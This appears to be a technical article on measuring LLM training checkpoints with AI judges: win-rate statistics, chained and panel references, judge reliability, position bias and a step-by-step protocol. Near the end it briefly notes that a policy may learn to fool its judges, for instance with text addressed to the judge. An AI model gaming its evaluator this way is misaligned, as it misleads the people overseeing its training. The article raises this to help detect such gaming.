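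When the win rate is close to 100 percent, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side is also unreliable, because the result depends on a handful of losses. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals fail on small evaluations and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. For 797 wins out of 805, the Wilson interval runs from 98.1 to 99.5 percent, or 3.9 to 5.3 logits.

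When a policy wins all 805 comparisons with the reference model, the gap between them has no finite estimate. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite estimates exist only if a chain of wins leads from every competitor to every other (recounted in Han, Luo and Xu, 2026, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*). No chain can start from a reference model that never wins. The data still give a lower bound. A policy that wins each comparison with probability p wins all 805 with probability p^805, which is below 5 percent when p is below 99.63 percent. The gap is therefore probably at least 5.6 logits, but two checkpoints with perfect records could be equally good or several logits apart.

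The conversion can't correct the judge's errors either. If the judge reverses 5 percent of its verdicts, the converted curve levels off at 2.9 logits however good the policy becomes. The conversion also can't restore a peak lost by averaging over dissimilar prompts, because it starts from the average.

### Linking checkpoints together

Researchers can avoid extreme win rates by using the run's own checkpoints as references. They compare an early checkpoint with the initial policy, a later checkpoint with the early one, and so on, then add up the gaps. Medical researchers do much the same when two drugs have each been tested against a third but never against each other. If the links' errors are independent, their variances add, as *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* explains:

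variance of the total = sum over links of 1 / (N × p(1 − p))

Suppose the final checkpoint is 4.6 logits better than the initial policy (a 99 percent win rate) and the links divide this distance evenly.

| Links | Win rate in each link | Standard error of the total, in logits | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.35 | 805 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.17 | 1,610 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.16 | 2,415 |
| 6 | 68% | 0.19 | 4,830 |
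| 12 | 59% | 0.25 | 9,660 |

Two links halve the error, and a third reduces it slightly more. Further links add more noise than they remove. Dividing 805 comparisons between two links still reduces the error to about 0.24, so the gain doesn't come only from the extra comparisons. A sensible rule is to switch to a new reference once the policy wins 80 to 90 percent of the time.

A long chain of comparisons is a poor way to measure a small decline. Han and colleagues treat the comparisons as an electrical network, in which the error of an estimated gap depends on the resistance between two competitors. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) had already shown that the error grows with the square root of the resistance. Each link in a chain adds resistance, and parallel routes reduce it. With four links between similar checkpoints,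 the estimated gap between the first and last has a standard error of 0.14 logits. A single direct comparison of those two gives 0.07, and combining it with the chain gives 0.06, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the direct comparison.

Judging two checkpoints against each other also takes fewer comparisons than judging each against a third model, even an ideal, evenly matched one. Detecting a fall of 0.3 logits takes about 170 comparisons directly, but about 340 prompts per checkpoint, or 680 comparisons in all, through the third model. *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons* gives the same four-to-one ratio for medical trials under similar assumptions.

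Adding gaps also assumes that they are consistent with one another. Results from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, allow a check. They trained a model in three rounds, and GPT-4 compared the versions on 256 prompts, in both orders. The baseline was an ordinary fine-tuned model. Counting ties as half, the results are:

| Comparison | Win rate | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|
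| Round 1 against the baseline | 49.8% | −0.01 |
| Round 2 against round 1 | 71.9% | 0.94 |
| Round 3 against round 2 | 67.6% | 0.74 |
| Sum of the three links | | 1.67 |
| Round 3 against the baseline, directly | 76.4% | 1.17 |

The chained estimate exceeds the direct result by 0.5 logits, about 2.4 standard errors if the four measurements are independent. Excluding ties widens the gap. The rounds may have improved the model on different prompts, or GPT-4 may have judged some pairings inconsistently. Both measures show a real rise, but an error of 0.5 logits in the chained estimate could hide a decline of 0.3 logits.

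Yuan and colleagues also had Claude 2 compare each new checkpoint with the previous one, every 200 steps on 253 prompts, to decide when to stop training. A comparison of that size can detect a change as small as about 0.25 logits. A policy that lost 0.1 logits between checks would probably pass each one and be half a logit worse after five, so the latest checkpoint should also be compared with the best earlier one.

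### A panel of references

Another option is to compare every checkpoint with several fixed references. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real users, averages a model's results against GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. Lin, Deng and colleagues chose references of different strengths because they considered a single reference noisy and biased.

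A panel of references stays sensitive to changes in the policy throughout its range. With references at 0, 3 and 6 logits, the slope of the average win rate stays between 0.10 and 0.11 for any policy between 0 and 6. With a single reference at 0, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.0025 over the same range. However, the panel needs three times as many comparisons, and many of them add little information if the policy stays near one reference. For a policy at 3 logits, the middle reference provides nearly three quarters of the information.

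Errors accumulate along a chain but not along a panel, and separate training runs can share the same panel. A chain is more useful when the policy ends up far better than any available reference. In both cases, researchers should plot the curve for each reference before averaging, because the curves can have different shapes.

Adding references doesn't make up for a bad first choice. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues added randomly chosen references one at a time, agreement with the full ranking improved by less than the difference in Kendall's τ between starting with a random model (0.92) and starting with the strongest one (0.82).

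They also calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs to tell two models apart when one does better on 55 percent of the prompts where they differ. It needs 1,012 with their most informative reference and 1,372 with o3, both more than the 750 in Arena-Hard v2.0. It is worth recording whether each win was slight or clear, because this reduced the number needed with a typical reference from 1,143 to 930.

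### Why more prompts can't settle a disagreement between judges

All of these calculations treat the judge as fixed, but another judge might prefer a different checkpoint. Anand measured how much this matters by having nine judges grade 42 systems from 0 to 5, three times each, on four sets of prompts. The systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. Anand then divided the variation in scores into components. When systems are compared on the same prompts by the same judges, the error variance of a system's score is

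σ²(system × prompt) / n_p + σ²(system × judge) / n_j + σ²(system × prompt × judge) / (n_p × n_j) + σ²(residual) / (n_p × n_j × n_r)

where n_p, n_j and n_r are the numbers of prompts, judges and repeated runs. The first term reflects that systems are good at different prompts. The second reflects that judges favour different systems, and the third that this favouritism varies with the prompt. The last is random variation between runs.

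The number of prompts appears in every term except the second. With one judge, adding prompts therefore gives a more precise estimate of that judge's opinion without showing whether other judges share it. Anand expresses the consequence as a *reliability*, the share of the variation between measured scores that reflects differences between systems on which judges generally agree. With one judge and unlimited prompts, it can't exceed

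σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

A common standard for reliability is 0.8.

| Prompts | Limit with one of nine judges | Limit with one of six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Chosen to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

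The last column assumes 30 prompts and three runs. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge served by a different route, so the remaining six are a better guide to current practice. Anand also used a generic rubric. On matched MT-Bench material, switching to the benchmark's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers raised the limit from 0.623 to 0.798.

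This limit on reliability, unlike a ceiling on scores, applies even when every score is near the middle of the scale. It can be raised only by using more judges or judges that agree better.

Asking judges to compare responses, instead of scoring them one at a time, raised the limit almost to 1. In a smaller trial, four judges compared responses from 12 systems with those from GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The limit was 0.986, with a 95 percent interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Win rates ranged from 10 to 87 percent, so saturation didn't produce this result. The estimate uses only 11 systems with complete data, but even the bottom of the interval is above every limit that Anand found for pointwise scores.

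One judge may still miss a small peak, even with a limit of 0.986. The limit is that high partly because the systems' win rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 28 points. The variance due to judges favouring different systems was 0.0011, which is a standard deviation of about 3 points per system. Two systems would therefore have to differ by about 9 points for one judge to separate them reliably, even with unlimited prompts. If win rates near a peak had a standard deviation of only 3 points across checkpoints, the same formula would give a limit of 0.45. That is probably too pessimistic, because judges should disagree less about neighbouring checkpoints with similar styles, but Anand didn't test checkpoints from a single run.

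Averaging several judges reduces the disagreement about as much as the formula predicts. The judges should come from different developers, since the open-weight judges in Anand's study disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them. Extra judges can also be a better use of money than extra prompts. With a limit of 1,080 pointwise grades per system on MT-Bench, the best design was 108 prompts, ten judges and one run.

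Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. On a set of human-rated summaries, using nine judges and 50 prompts instead of one judge and 10 prompts raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with experts, measured by Kendall's τ, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### Position bias

In Anand's pairwise trial, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often on average when their response came first. This advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25 points for one. If the advantage changes during training, it could create or hide a peak in the win-rate curve.

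Researchers can't just subtract an average position bias, because judges differ in the size and even the direction of that bias. All three judges in *BayesJudge* (2026) leaned toward the second response, but to different degrees. When the order affected the verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently chose the second response 87 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It is safer to show the judge every pair in both orders.

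Controlling for position bias is especially important for linked checkpoints, since *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that the bias occurs mostly on close pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot responses, even the most consistent of eight judges contradicted itself 24 percent of the time when the order of the responses was swapped.

Counting contradictory verdicts as ties removes the bias but makes the comparison less sensitive. If half of all comparisons end in such ties and the later checkpoint loses 60 percent of the rest, its win rate is 45 percent instead of 40, and sensitivity falls about as much as it would if half the prompts were discarded. Even so, it is better to make the judge choose a winner each time than to offer it a tie, because Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties increased both position bias and intransitivity.

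The order in which a rubric lists its grades can also affect which grade a pointwise judge chooses. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied that order over ten judgments per response. This improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 cases compared with ten judgments in the standard order. The improvement was mainly for the most biased judges, and agreement never clearly fell.

### A protocol and its costs

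The following steps assume a run with 12 checkpoints, 805 prompts and one reference model.

1. **Pin the judge.** Use a dated version or, better, fixed open weights, and save every response so that another judge can score it later. This costs little with a hosted judge, while open weights require suitable hardware. In Anand's audit of published comparisons, about 39 percent of papers pinned a judge version and 16 percent controlled the order of responses. Researchers who repeat verdicts should also turn off caching. Anand's service at first returned stored copies for 99.8 percent of repeated requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

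2. **Pilot the references.** Testing five candidates against three checkpoints on ten prompts, in both orders, takes 300 calls. The aim is to find a reference that the checkpoints near the suspected peak beat about half the time. Ten prompts can rule out a hopeless reference but can't distinguish two good ones.

3. **Score all checkpoints in one batch.** This takes 19,320 calls with both orders. At the price that AlpacaFarm paid in 2023, they would cost about $116, though a judge that reasons at length may cost much more. The calls should run in random order, so that if the provider changes the model partway through, the change affects all checkpoints alike instead of creating a step in the curve. An anchor audit is still necessary for comparing the results with an older curve.

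4. **Report ties and top scores.** For each checkpoint, give the shares of wins, losses and ties, and for pointwise scores, the share of responses with the maximum grade. These figures cost nothing extra and show whether the measure still had room to move.

5. **Give an interval for the drop after the peak.** If the true win rate stayed at 50 percent throughout and the errors were independent, the highest of 12 readings would average almost 3 points above it, so some decline would appear by chance. To avoid this, choose the peak using half of the prompts, then compare that checkpoint directly with the last one on the other half. This adds about 800 calls, and a fall of 0.3 logits would be about three standard errors if ties are rare.

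6. **Repeat with a second judge and a second metric.** Rescoring everything doubles the cost of the third step. Rescoring only the first, best and last checkpoints takes 4,830 calls and is enough to check whether the rise and fall appear again, though not exactly where the peak lies. The second metric should capture something that the win rate can miss, such as the share of severe failures.

7. **Have people compare and read late outputs.** All the earlier steps can succeed even if the policy has learned to fool both judges.

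The last step is fairly cheap because people only need to compare the best checkpoint with the final one. About 350 comparisons give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 0.3 logits. At AlpacaFarm's crowdworker prices, they would cost around $100, about as much as measuring the whole curve with the judge. Experts would cost far more, and crowdworkers have biases of their own, including a preference for long answers.

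Researchers can try to save on human labels by using them to correct the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all prompts + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled prompts

Arawjo's software requires at least 15 labels and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict human verdicts poorly. Testing the judge's uncorrected scores produces too many false findings. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding is greatest when the judge and humans agree almost perfectly.

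The correction may save little here. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. When verdicts are evenly split, an agreement rate of a corresponds to a correlation of 2a − 1, so the 65 percent agreement that Dubois and colleagues measured for GPT-4 gives a squared correlation of 0.09, and the 80 percent that Zheng and colleagues found gives 0.36. Two checkpoints from the same run are likely to be harder to tell apart than the responses in those studies, so it is safer to rely on the human comparisons alone.

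People should also read some of the late responses in full, without seeing the judge's scores. Reading 50 takes an hour or two and can reveal failures that a win rate may reward, such as text addressed to the judge, repeated templates or replies in the wrong language.
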